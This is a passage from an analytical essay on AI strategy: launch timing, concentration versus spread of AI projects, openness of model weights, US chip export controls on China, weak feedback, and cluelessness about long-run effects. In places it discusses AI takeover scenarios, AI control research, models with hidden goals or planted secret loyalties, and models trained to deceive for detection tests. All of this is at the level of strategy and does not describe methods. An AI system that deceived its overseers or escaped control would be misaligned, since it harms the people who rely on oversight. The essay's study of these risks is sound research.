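which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Waiting allows safety research to lower the risk, but people die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly rate of death now, m₁ the much lower rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

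(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

As with the pause, the gain from safety progress has to exceed the danger of remaining in the present situation. Here that danger includes ordinary deaths from ageing and disease. The formula gives the following delays:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
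| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Good news about safety research can therefore be a reason for either more or less delay. With a starting risk of 20 percent, increasing yearly progress from 10 to 50 percent makes it worth waiting almost two years longer. Increasing it further to 90 percent halves the best delay, because the work finishes sooner.

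Giving less weight to distant years can also favour either a later or an earlier launch. It normally favours a later one, because it reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, while an early death still counts almost in full. But if life after superintelligence would be much better than life today, discounting favours an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants to reach that life soon.

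Bostrom then divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, no system yet counts as superintelligence, so safety researchers have to work on weaker ones. In the second, they can study the system directly, and he expects a burst of safety progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, a pause of months or a few years in the second phase is worthwhile, and it can also be worth speeding up the first phase to reach the second sooner, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A year's delay can thus be harmful before the system exists and beneficial afterwards.

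The number of leading projects limits how long that late pause can last. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the front-runner uses up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a matter of months. If several developers are level, only an agreement or a government could create a longer pause. He worries that a government ban might exempt the military, or that a temporary measure might become permanent. His argument for hurrying through the first phase is therefore weaker when several developers are competing, because they might reach the point for pausing early and then be unable to stop.

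In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the overall direction of Bostrom's argument, which he reads as mostly in favour of rushing. He calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so he is one of the older people whose interests Bostrom thinks an early launch would tend to serve, but he writes that he fears AI will kill him before he is 65.

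Bostrom doesn't recommend any policy based on his models. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, he wrote that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but had set it aside. That analysis could reverse much of the case for speed, because the deaths that count against waiting in his models would matter little compared with the loss of all future generations.

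### Fewer projects or more

People's views on how many leading AI projects there should be depend on which catastrophe they fear. In November 2025, Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about losing control of AI often want only a few developers. Two developers can coordinate more easily than ten and are easier for a government to regulate. But if this approach succeeds, a very small group will control an extremely powerful technology, and Toner thinks such arrangements have historically been "really bad" for everyone else.

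She thinks people should worry about the dangers of both concentration and the widest possible spread, and plan from the start how to spread power again once the worst danger has passed. She recommends neither option, and thinks each camp tends to treat the danger that worries the other as negligible. She also expects some concentration whatever anyone does, as long as progress requires huge amounts of computing power that only rich companies and governments can afford.

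Rob Wiblin, who interviewed both Toner and Karnofsky, told Toner that many obvious ways to reduce one danger increase the other, so the choice of policy depends on how likely each danger is relative to the other. People who know the subject equally well put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2.

Suppose that merging the leading projects into one would halve the risk of losing control but add 5 percentage points to the risk that a small group seizes power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. For someone who puts the risk of losing control at 1 in 2, the merger removes 25 points of risk and adds 5. For someone who puts it at 1 in 1,000, the merger removes a twentieth of a point and adds the same 5. They disagree about whether the merger is worthwhile, and neither is likely to change their mind. The merger breaks even when the risk of losing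 control is 10 percent, so reversals should be most common among people whose estimates are near that figure. The break-even point also depends on people's values, and would be 5 percent if a seizure of power were only half as bad as losing control.

Facts about the technology can also change the odds. Toner says that if AI remains a tool without goals of its own, there is much less reason to fear an AI takeover, but concentrated power remains a danger. Wiblin traces the preference for a single project partly to an old expectation that AI would improve itself extremely fast with modest computing power, which would have concentrated power anyway. He said in 2025 that people believed this much less than they had 15 years earlier. Someone who changes their mind about the speed of AI progress therefore has reason to reconsider how many projects there should be.

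Karnofsky is more pessimistic. He told 80,000 Hours that he fears both AI systems and "the wrong humans" taking over the world, and that reducing one danger can increase the other. He thinks almost any action that affects policy has close to a 50 percent chance of doing harm, because it makes control of AI either more or less centralised. He extends this to technical research, because politicians' choices will depend partly on how manageable the technical problems look.

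Karnofsky's rule is too strong as a general rule, because an action can make systems much safer while shifting centralisation only slightly. The rule is most plausible for actions whose main effect is to shift control, such as merging projects or limiting who may buy chips. Toner thought it "probably directionally right" that keeping most of the world's computing power in the United States would leave other countries vulnerable, even though she considers some export controls well justified.

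Wiblin suggested preparing policies in both directions, so that governments can respond to whichever threat turns out to be larger. Karnofsky replied that this isn't neutral either, because nobody knows who will be in power when the time comes to choose. He has wondered whether countries would find it easier to agree on the more modest goal of getting through the arrival of advanced AI without big changes in the balance of power.

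Some work should help whichever danger is greater. Toner recommends more disclosure by AI companies, more technical expertise in government, and stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Wiblin's example is research that detects hidden goals in a model, which could reveal both goals that arose by accident in training and secret loyalties that somebody planted to seize power.

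The number of leading projects can also change how useful an action is without changing whether it helps or harms. Karnofsky observes that if ten companies have similar models, protecting one of them from theft achieves little, because a thief can steal from another. If each company independently has an 80 percent chance of preventing theft, the chance that no model is stolen is 64 percent with two companies and 11 percent with ten. Protecting only some companies against sabotage is still useful, since three reliable models out of ten are much better than none.

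### Openness

Publishing AI work can change both timelines and the number of leading projects. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes several things a developer can be open about, including source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is plausibly good for both present people and future generations. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities is harder to judge, because it may tighten the competition around the time that advanced AI arrives.

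Publication can do harm by shrinking the leader's lead. Suppose a safety method would slow the leader by four months. A developer with a six-month lead can use it and still finish first. If publication cuts the lead to three months, the developer has to choose between using the method and finishing first. This happens even if every reader is as careful as the leader, because no developer can then use the method and still be confident of finishing first.

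In *Clopen AI* (2016), partly a response to Bostrom's analysis, Krakovna wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to build human-level AI and determine its values. She also reported that AI safety researchers disagreed among themselves. Because openness reduces that concentration, it weakens the monopoly that others feared but also strengthens the competition that Bostrom worried about.

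Much of the recent debate is about open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download and modify them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how quickly such models followed closed ones in 2025. OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models early in the year. Within months OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead with new closed models, and then a DeepSeek update nearly caught up. This suggests that open releases shorten the leaders' margins, although DeepSeek might have caught up just as quickly with a closed model. It does not necessarily suggest that open releases speed up the leaders.

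Economic evidence supports the effect on competition. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), the numbers of open-weight models and of organisations making them have grown faster than their closed equivalents since 2023. In one marketplace, the shares of open and closed models rise and fall with their relative prices and capabilities, as we would expect if customers treat them as substitutes. Some commentators hope this competition will limit the power of large technology firms. Critics answer that users can remove a published model's safeguards, and that its maker can't fix a flaw in every copy.

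*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds that restricting customers to closed models on the developers' own servers further concentrates power in a few companies. It also cites recent arguments that many harms come less from openness than from how capable and widely available a model is, since people misuse popular closed models too. That reasoning works well for today's common abuses but is weaker for a future model that could help someone build a weapon, because a company can cut off a user of a closed model but not someone with a downloaded copy.

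The effect on timelines is less clear. Published work lets other developers skip steps, which should speed them up. But complete openness slows the race in Gan's model. People's verdicts on openness therefore depend on two uncertain judgements:

| | Openness speeds up AI | Openness slows the race |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control is the greater danger | Probably against openness | Divided: slower, but more projects to control |
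| Concentrated power is the greater danger | Divided: power spreads, but with less time to prepare | Probably for openness |

Someone in one of the divided cells could change their verdict after a modest change in either judgement. Someone who moved from the top left cell to the bottom right would reverse their verdict completely, even though the same developer had released the same model.

### Unknown dates and unknown numbers

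An action's effects on timelines and on the number of leading projects can interact in a way that changes whether the action helps or harms overall. The evidence for this comes entirely from reasoning or formal models, and nobody has observed such a reversal in practice.

The second test is harder to pass because interactions occur in every discipline. Irrigation helps a dry field and damages a waterlogged one, but the farmer can check the soil before watering. AI strategists have to judge an action by future conditions. They don't know when very capable AI will arrive or how many projects will then be in the lead, and the action itself may change both.

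Central bankers also act on forecasts. Raising interest rates helps an overheating economy and hurts a weak one, and the bank may not know which it will face in a year. But recessions and spells of inflation usually end, while the two dangers on either side of the polarity question, losing control of AI and a permanent seizure of power, might never end. This makes AI strategy harder than monetary policy in one respect, because a cautious person can't accept a little more of one danger and expect to fix it later.

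Some decisions about timelines and the number of leading projects are easier to undo than others. A developer that regrets a pause can start training again, though it may have lost its lead. A government that regrets merging several projects can try to break them up, though whoever controls the merged project would resist. A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can't recall the copies.

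## Why mistaken signs go uncorrected

A developer that misjudges the effect of a pause may never find out, because nobody can rerun the year without the pause, and the outcome that matters most, whether advanced AI arrives safely, is still in the future. By contrast, a farmer who mistakenly waters a soaked field will see the crop suffer within weeks and can do better next year.

Arguments for reversal come from factors such as rivals' responses or side effects on timelines, which can make a seemingly good action harmful. Missing feedback doesn't create these arguments, but they accumulate without feedback to settle them.

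### How open arguments accumulate

Suppose people raise λ new reversal arguments a year, and each takes W years on average to settle. In the long run, the number of open arguments is

N = λW

By Little's law, a result from the study of queues, the average number of open arguments equals the rate at which new ones appear times the average time each takes to settle. With four new arguments a year, a field that settles each one in two years has 8 open on average. A field that takes twenty years has 80, even though new arguments appear no faster. The four a year is only an illustration, since nobody has counted the arguments in AI strategy.

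The larger the backlog of open arguments, the less anyone can trust a verdict. Suppose an action does 5 units of good before the open arguments are counted, and each of them will eventually raise or lower its value by one unit, independently and with equal probability. The chance that the action turns out harmful is about 4 percent with 8 open arguments and about 29 percent with 80.

If four arguments arise each year and each takes exactly twenty years to settle, the field has 40 open after ten years and 80 after twenty. AI strategy is a young field, so we should expect unsettled arguments to accumulate for a while even if people raise new ones at a constant rate. Arguments can also leave the backlog without new evidence, when somebody finds a flaw in them or events make them irrelevant.

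### When experience teaches good judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two set out to map their disagreement about experts and found that they mostly agreed. Reliable intuition requires an environment with regular, valid cues and enough practice to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback has to be immediate and accurate.

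An experienced fire commander has seen many fires, and a burning building usually shows signs before it collapses. A stock trader has plenty of practice but few valid cues, because the price already reflects public information. Long-term political forecasting also offers few valid cues. Philip Tetlock followed expert forecasts of political events for about fifteen years and found that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that large historical developments are too complex to forecast far ahead.

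AI strategy meets neither condition well. Nobody has yet seen very advanced AI arrive, so nobody knows which of today's signs are valid cues to how it will go. There are also few opportunities for practice, with a handful of leading developers, a few pauses and one major set of controls on AI chips.

This is far from enough. By a rough calculation, an observer would need to know the true effect of about 190 projects to tell Wiblin's 60/40 odds for a safety project from an even chance, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 51/49 from an even chance would take about 19,600 projects.

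A project's true effects are also hard to observe, because no one can see what would have happened without it. People therefore rely on proxies such as citations, funding and number of users. A project's total effect is roughly its adoption multiplied by the effect of each use, and these proxies track only adoption. If a safety technique does slight harm each time a developer uses it, perhaps by creating false confidence, then going from ten users to a hundred multiplies the harm by ten, while funders see a success. Some people in AI safety call this hidden failure.

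Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease. A government that expects its rival to race could make a similar mistake. If it hurries to get ahead and the rival hurries in response, the original forecast looks correct.

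Confidence depends largely on whether the evidence fits together, so it can't replace feedback. People can become very sure from weak, repetitive evidence, which is a danger in a small field whose members read the same essays. Even good feedback may not remove unwarranted confidence. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain that he understood each one. Statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of certainty remained.

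### Two predictions about chip controls

US chip controls on China are a fair test of how much people can learn from experience. They began four years ago, many analysts follow them closely, and much of what they affect can be counted.

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first rules restricting sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended them a year later. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Biden administration as seeing such controls as an underused way to slow China's development of advanced AI.

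Supporters predicted that the controls would slow China, which could not make enough good chips of its own. Critics predicted that the controls would intensify the race and push China to build its own chip industry, leaving the United States with a stronger competitor and less leverage. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, identifies the first camp with Anthropic and other advocates of tight controls, and the second with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Each company has a commercial interest in its position, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

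The two predictions are compatible. The first is about the direct effect of the controls and the second is about China's response, so the sign of the overall effect depends on which is larger and on the period considered.

### The evidence to late 2026

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That was less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies owned, and the share had fallen over time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, and estimates that China has the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip), or an eighth of the world's total. A companion ChinaTalk estimate,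 based on how much computing China's AI services need, came to almost the same figure, though its author warned that both could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

China's production of AI chips has grown but remains small. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chips in 2024, while Chinese buyers legally received about a million from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Demand exceeds what Huawei can make. Bloomberg's *Huawei set to unveil new AI chips as it challenges Nvidia*, from September 2026, reports that the company had raised the price of one chip by 60 percent, citing tight supplies of components. It also reports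 that leading Chinese labs still train mostly on Nvidia chips and use domestic chips more for running finished models.

Critics of the controls focus on the trend. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, writes that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago, and that uncertainty about future supplies has since led them to invest in alternatives. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate supporters. Some leading labs are now trying to train on domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training the next generation of its Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to people familiar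 with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

Smuggling makes all these figures uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. Documented cases alone come to nearly 300,000, or a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. Legal and domestic supply is therefore about 1.2 million, and the total is between 1.5 and 2.8 million, depending on how much smuggling went undetected. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

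Smuggling weakens both predictions, because a lab that can get Nvidia chips on the black market loses less from the controls and has less reason to switch to Huawei.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed. Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as showing them nearly level, and presents DeepSeek's R1 model of early 2025 as proof that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient. DeepSeek succeeded using the H800, a chip Nvidia had weakened to stay under the American limits. Chinese labs have also trained models to imitate the output of stronger American ones, a technique called distillation. A narrow gap could therefore reflect ingenuity, legal loopholes, smuggling or imitation, and only ingenuity supports the claim that the controls backfired.

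In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security explains how controls can matter while the gap stays small. Advancing the frontier takes ever more computing power, but the cost of reaching any given level keeps falling, so a country with fewer chips can follow closely without being able to lead. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, cites a CNBC report that new restrictions on chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

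### A policy that kept changing

The effects of chip controls are hard to measure partly because the controls have changed almost every year. The United States tightened them in 2023 and again in 2024, and in January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a separate rule, which extended controls to the affiliates of blacklisted companies.

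In January 2026 the bureau loosened the controls. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that it stopped presuming it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, and for similar or weaker chips, and began reviewing applications case by case. Ten months later it tightened the controls sharply. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, especially in Southeast Asia. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that data centres now need a licence to rent these companies more than a set amount of computing power.

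Officials disagreed about this rule. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the bureau's own announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, a sign of a split within the government. After four years of experience, officials still did not agree on how far the controls should go.

China's policy changed too. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter and so a weaker source, reports that Chinese customs officers were told to block the H200 in the same month that Washington cleared it for sale. According to the US commerce secretary, Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China by April. This looks like strong evidence for the critics, since Beijing seemed to prefer self-reliance even when it could buy the chips. But it also weakens their proposed remedy, because selling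 chips can't keep China dependent if China won't buy them. By November the picture was less clear, because some Chinese companies had been planning to run models on H200s when Nvidia's shipments stopped.

### Why four years have not settled the sign

Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, so it is hard to tell which of its actions were responses to them. The critics often cite its national chip funds, which Defence24 puts at $22 billion in 2014, $29 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. The 2024 fund might be a reaction to the controls, but the first fund came eight years before them. If the funds had kept growing at the same proportional rate, the 2024 fund would have been about $38 billion, which leaves about $9 billion that the controls might explain. Even that estimate is shaky, because the United States began restricting some chip technology in 2018,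 and the 2019 fund may already have been partly a response.

The two predictions also cover different periods. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, thinks that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. Suppose controls leave China with less computing power than it would otherwise have until 2032, and more after that. The controls would hold China back if the decisive AI systems arrive in 2029 but strengthen it if those systems arrive in 2036. Two analysts who agree about every fact to date could therefore disagree about the sign because they expect those systems at different times.

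Rhodium traces much of the dispute to a question about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If fully automating this process would give the leader a decisive advantage, delaying a rival by a few years could be worthwhile even if it made the rival stronger later. If the effects come gradually, the long-run strength of each country's industry matters more.

Rhodium has also modelled two policies up to 2030. One lets Chinese companies rent American chips through US cloud companies, and the other enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and sales. The table gives the American stock of AI computing power in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use.

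| | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

The critics argue that strict enforcement would itself move China from the left column to the right. If it did so completely, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under the looser policy with slow growth. So in these scenarios, China's response can cancel the direct effect of strict enforcement by 2030 but not outweigh it. The critics could still be right about the years after 2030, or if China's industry grew faster than in Rhodium's optimistic case.

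Rhodium also expects strict enforcement to widen the gap to twelvefold in 2027, compared with a peak of sevenfold under the looser policy. People can check this prediction within about a year, although they would need better data on smuggling to do it properly. Rhodium thinks the most likely policy is a muddle between the two, which would make the result harder to interpret.

Even perfect data on computing power would not settle whether a larger American lead makes the arrival of advanced AI go better. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a lead might make a deal to avoid racing easier to reach, because when two countries are level, the one that breaks the deal could win. Those who favour tight controls similarly argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows too. But a lead could also tempt the leading country to press on, or frighten the other side into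 taking risks. China's commerce ministry condemned the November rule as an abuse of export controls, but the controls had not ended top-level contact, since Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen days after the rule came out.

Without a clear test, people tend to fit new facts into the view they already hold. A report in 2026 documented hundreds of attempts by Chinese military bodies to obtain restricted Nvidia chips. Castro writes that many policymakers saw this as confirmation that export controls should be tighter, while he asked whether the controls were working at all.

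The controls may also have had a different sign in 2022 than they have now. If China has already committed to domestic chips, much of its response has happened and would continue without the controls. Someone who thinks the original decision was a mistake could therefore oppose lifting the controls without reversing their view of that decision, because lifting them would give China better chips without undoing its push for independence.

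### Where feedback has improved

Some questions about the controls have become easier to answer. In 2022 it was unclear how quickly Chinese labs could replace Nvidia chips for training, and by late 2026 most of them had not done so. DeepSeek is trying to train its next model on Huawei chips, and success would show that domestic hardware can handle training at the frontier. Investigators and researchers have also shown that enough computing power reached China through smuggling and foreign data centres to blunt the controls. China's progress under leaky controls is therefore poor evidence about what strict ones would do.

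Technical safety research has gained more feedback. Karnofsky said in 2025 that safety work used to consist mostly of theorising and persuading people to care, with little sign of whether it helped. He now sees dozens of well-defined projects with measurable results. For example, researchers can train a model to deceive and then check whether a detection method catches it, and a company can count how many jailbreaks a new filter blocks.

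However, when Wiblin asked whether this had made it clearer that a given project does good overall, Karnofsky said it had helped only somewhat. A test can show that a detection method works, but not how developers will respond to it. This fits what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, can judge accounts receivable reliably but be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A safety researcher can likewise be an expert on whether a filter works but no better than anyone else at judging whether it makes the world safer.

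The events of 2026 also settled some older questions, but not whether the actions involved helped or did harm. Anthropic's delay showed that a leading developer will sometimes hold back alone, but nobody knows yet whether it reduced the danger. Outsiders still can't check Karnofsky's 2025 prediction that if Anthropic slowed down, rivals would welcome the better chance of winning.

An argument stays open until someone has settled its slowest step. In the backlog example, if two of the four new arguments each year concern things people can measure within two years, and the other two still take twenty, the long-run backlog is 2 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 44 instead of 80. The slow arguments make up 40 of those 44, so answering the easy questions even faster would hardly reduce the backlog further.

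### A multiplier for the other mechanisms

By itself, missing feedback fails the first test because it doesn't explain why an action that looks good would turn out to be harmful. It makes the other mechanisms matter more, because without feedback their arguments stay unsettled and mistaken signs can persist.

On the second test, AI strategy clearly does worse than parts of global health where researchers can run trials. It differs less from other long-range policy, and the chip dispute is much older than today's AI. In the early 2000s, according to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, American officials tried to limit China's access to advanced computer chips and even talked of keeping it two generations behind. Partly in response, China tried harder to build its own industry. *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023) reviews earlier efforts to deny technology to countries seeking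 weapons of mass destruction, and finds that they slowed determined buyers but rarely stopped them, and also spurred domestic development. Analysts have had decades to study these cases and are still weighing the delay against the domestic development.

In AI strategy, unlike in most of these older fields, answers may come too late to correct mistakes. A trade official who misjudges one set of controls can apply the lesson to the next. But many arguments in AI strategy may be settled only when very advanced AI exists, after the decisions they concern have been made. Short timelines would settle these arguments sooner, but they would also leave less time to act on the answers.

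## Disputed goals and the reach of the consequences counted

Even perfect feedback would not settle every argument in AI strategy. Two people could agree about what an action caused and still disagree about whether it did good, because they want different outcomes or count different consequences. Some reversals may therefore come from how people judge actions, and would occur in any field where people judged actions the same way.

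In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether AI is especially prone to accidental harm, since people in any field can promote the wrong idea or annoy a useful ally. Karnofsky thought AI was somewhat worse than global health, because people in AI pull in opposite directions. But he thought a bigger problem, which would affect any cause, was that the more beings someone takes into account, up to everyone who will ever live, the less they know about whether an action does good.

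### Coalitions that want the opposite

Nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. Some people would rather spend the money elsewhere, but hardly anyone wants more children to die. In AI, Karnofsky says, whatever a person is trying to do, some coalition is trying to do the exact opposite. Some groups want to slow development while others want to speed it up, and some want to restrict powerful models while others want to publish them.

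Two camps can oppose each other for decades without anyone changing their mind, so disagreement alone isn't reversal. But organised opposition can make an action backfire. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a possible case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They write that people sceptical of catastrophic AI risk came together as a camp in 2024, largely during the debate over California's AI safety bill. The opponents included companies protecting their interests and scholars who thought the government was overstepping its authority. The bill's supporters therefore helped create lasting opposition to later bills, though similar groups might have formed anyway.

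Almost every proposal in AI also has critics with a motive to show that it would backfire, whereas a malaria researcher has little reason to look for ways that saving children could do harm. The critics' scrutiny produces more arguments for reversal, though some of the extra arguments will be right.

### Counting everyone who will ever live

A child saved from malaria by a bed net may grow up, work and have children, and they will all affect other people. Some of these effects will be good and some bad, and nobody can trace them for more than a few generations. Karnofsky's near-even odds for bed nets come from effects like these.

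Suppose the known benefit of a bed net is 1 unit, and its unknown later effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability that the net does good overall is Φ(1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If someone counts only the next few decades and σ is 0.5, the probability is about 98 percent. If they count all future generations and σ is 10, it is about 54 percent.

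The expected benefit is 1 in both cases, so a donor has the same reason to buy the net. Wider scope produces reversals only because it adds larger considerations. Suppose a new argument shifts the estimate by a random amount, again normally distributed around zero. If the typical size of these shifts (their standard deviation) is 0.3, an argument will almost never turn an estimate of +1 negative, but if it is 3, an argument will do so 37 percent of the time. An argument about whether bed nets speed up population growth, and whether that helps civilisation last, could easily be that large.

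Few people judge bed nets by their effects over billions of years, but Karnofsky thinks most people who go into AI hope to improve the next several billion years. Comparing a bed net judged over thirty years with a safety project judged over a billion therefore mistakes a difference in the standard of judgement for a difference between the fields. He suggests that someone who wants a smaller but more reliable benefit might do better to work on global poverty or farm animal welfare.

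### No verdict unless every estimate agrees

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about how altruists should make decisions, argued in a 2025 series of posts that people who want to do the most good for everyone, in all places and times, have no justification on those grounds for preferring any action to any other. He summarises the argument in *Cluelessness* (2026) and stresses that other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, still apply.

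He starts from what he calls unawareness. A description such as "rogue AI takes over" covers a huge range of possible futures, some much better than others, and there are also futures that nobody has thought of. A standard expected value calculation needs a probability and a value for each outcome. DiGiovanni thinks any exact figure for such vague categories would be arbitrary, so he works with sets of figures:

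1. List the hypotheses that come to mind, and add a catch-all for everything else.
2. Divide each hypothesis into more specific versions, and give each version a value.
3. Keep every probability distribution over these versions that seems reasonable, instead of choosing one.
4. Calculate each action's expected value under every distribution that remains.

One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of the distributions. If the first action has the higher expected value under some distributions and the second under others, the two are incomparable. This is different from a tie, because adding a small bonus to one action would break a tie but leave incomparable actions incomparable. Rough figures can still be enough to compare two actions, just as people know that the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing the exact height of either.

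DiGiovanni applies the method to AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from taking over even if their goals are bad. He considers four kinds of long-run future and makes what he calls wild guesses about how the research would change the probability of each. In one pair of examples, only the value of a future under benevolent humans differs:

| Long-run future | Change in probability | Value in the first example | Value in the second example |
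|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI in control | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans in control | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Every other possibility | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |

The net effect is the sum of each change in probability multiplied by the value of that future. In the first example it is

−0.020 × 0.7 + 0.010 × 2.0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

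and in the second it is

−0.020 × 0.7 + 0.010 × 0.2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = −0.0122

The research reduces the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points in both examples, but it does good in the first and harm in the second. DiGiovanni finds the low value of 0.2 conceivable because humans might reflect less than AI systems before permanently settling their values, or might be unusually stubborn about philosophy.

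The research is beneficial on balance only if the expected value of a future under benevolent humans is above 1.42. Someone who thinks the value must be either 2.0 or 0.2 should oppose the research if they are 60 percent sure of the higher figure, but support it if they are 75 percent sure. DiGiovanni thinks there is no good reason to choose 60 percent over 75, so his method does not determine whether to support the research.

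Anyone who followed this method would have fewer verdicts to reverse. On DiGiovanni's view, many reversals happen because people insist on a definite answer and then replace one arbitrary number with another. But part of his evidence that we understand so little is that considerations have changed sign in the past. It is somewhat circular to use those changes to support his argument and also use the argument to explain them, and people disagree about how many clear changes of sign there have been.

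### Replies to the argument

Ngo, one of the critics DiGiovanni answers, objects that the argument proves too much, because people never have a complete list of outcomes, even in simple decisions, and we presumably aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that we are clueless about a decision only when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. When someone eats a sandwich, the physics is well understood and past sandwiches were harmless, so every reasonable way of filling in the details gives the same verdict.

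This seems right about sandwiches, but it doesn't show when unknown effects should make us suspend judgement. Few people would suspend judgement about pressing a button that was certain to kill everyone, even though its effects on the rest of the universe are unknown. Real decisions about AI lie somewhere between the sandwich and the far future, and we might still be able to judge an action that has a strong, well-understood effect.

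William MacAskill and Soares argue that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out in expectation because nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consequence should change our beliefs about those we haven't discovered, so we can't assume they cancel out. A reader of *Cluelessness* replied that we should then update in the direction the evidence points, but DiGiovanni thinks it points in several directions, with no clear way to combine them. His point about new discoveries shows that perfect cancellation isn't guaranteed, but it gives less reason to expect a large imbalance. A person can still treat zero as a rough estimate without believing it is exact.

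Lewis, another critic, argues that our intuitions about what does good need only be slightly better than chance. Karnofsky reasons similarly, putting his chance of doing good at just above one half and working on AI safety anyway. DiGiovanni objects that the evidence for such intuitions comes mostly from short-term forecasting, and that personal interests and chance conversations influence which considerations people notice. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether Karnofsky's tiny margin reflects knowledge or optimism.

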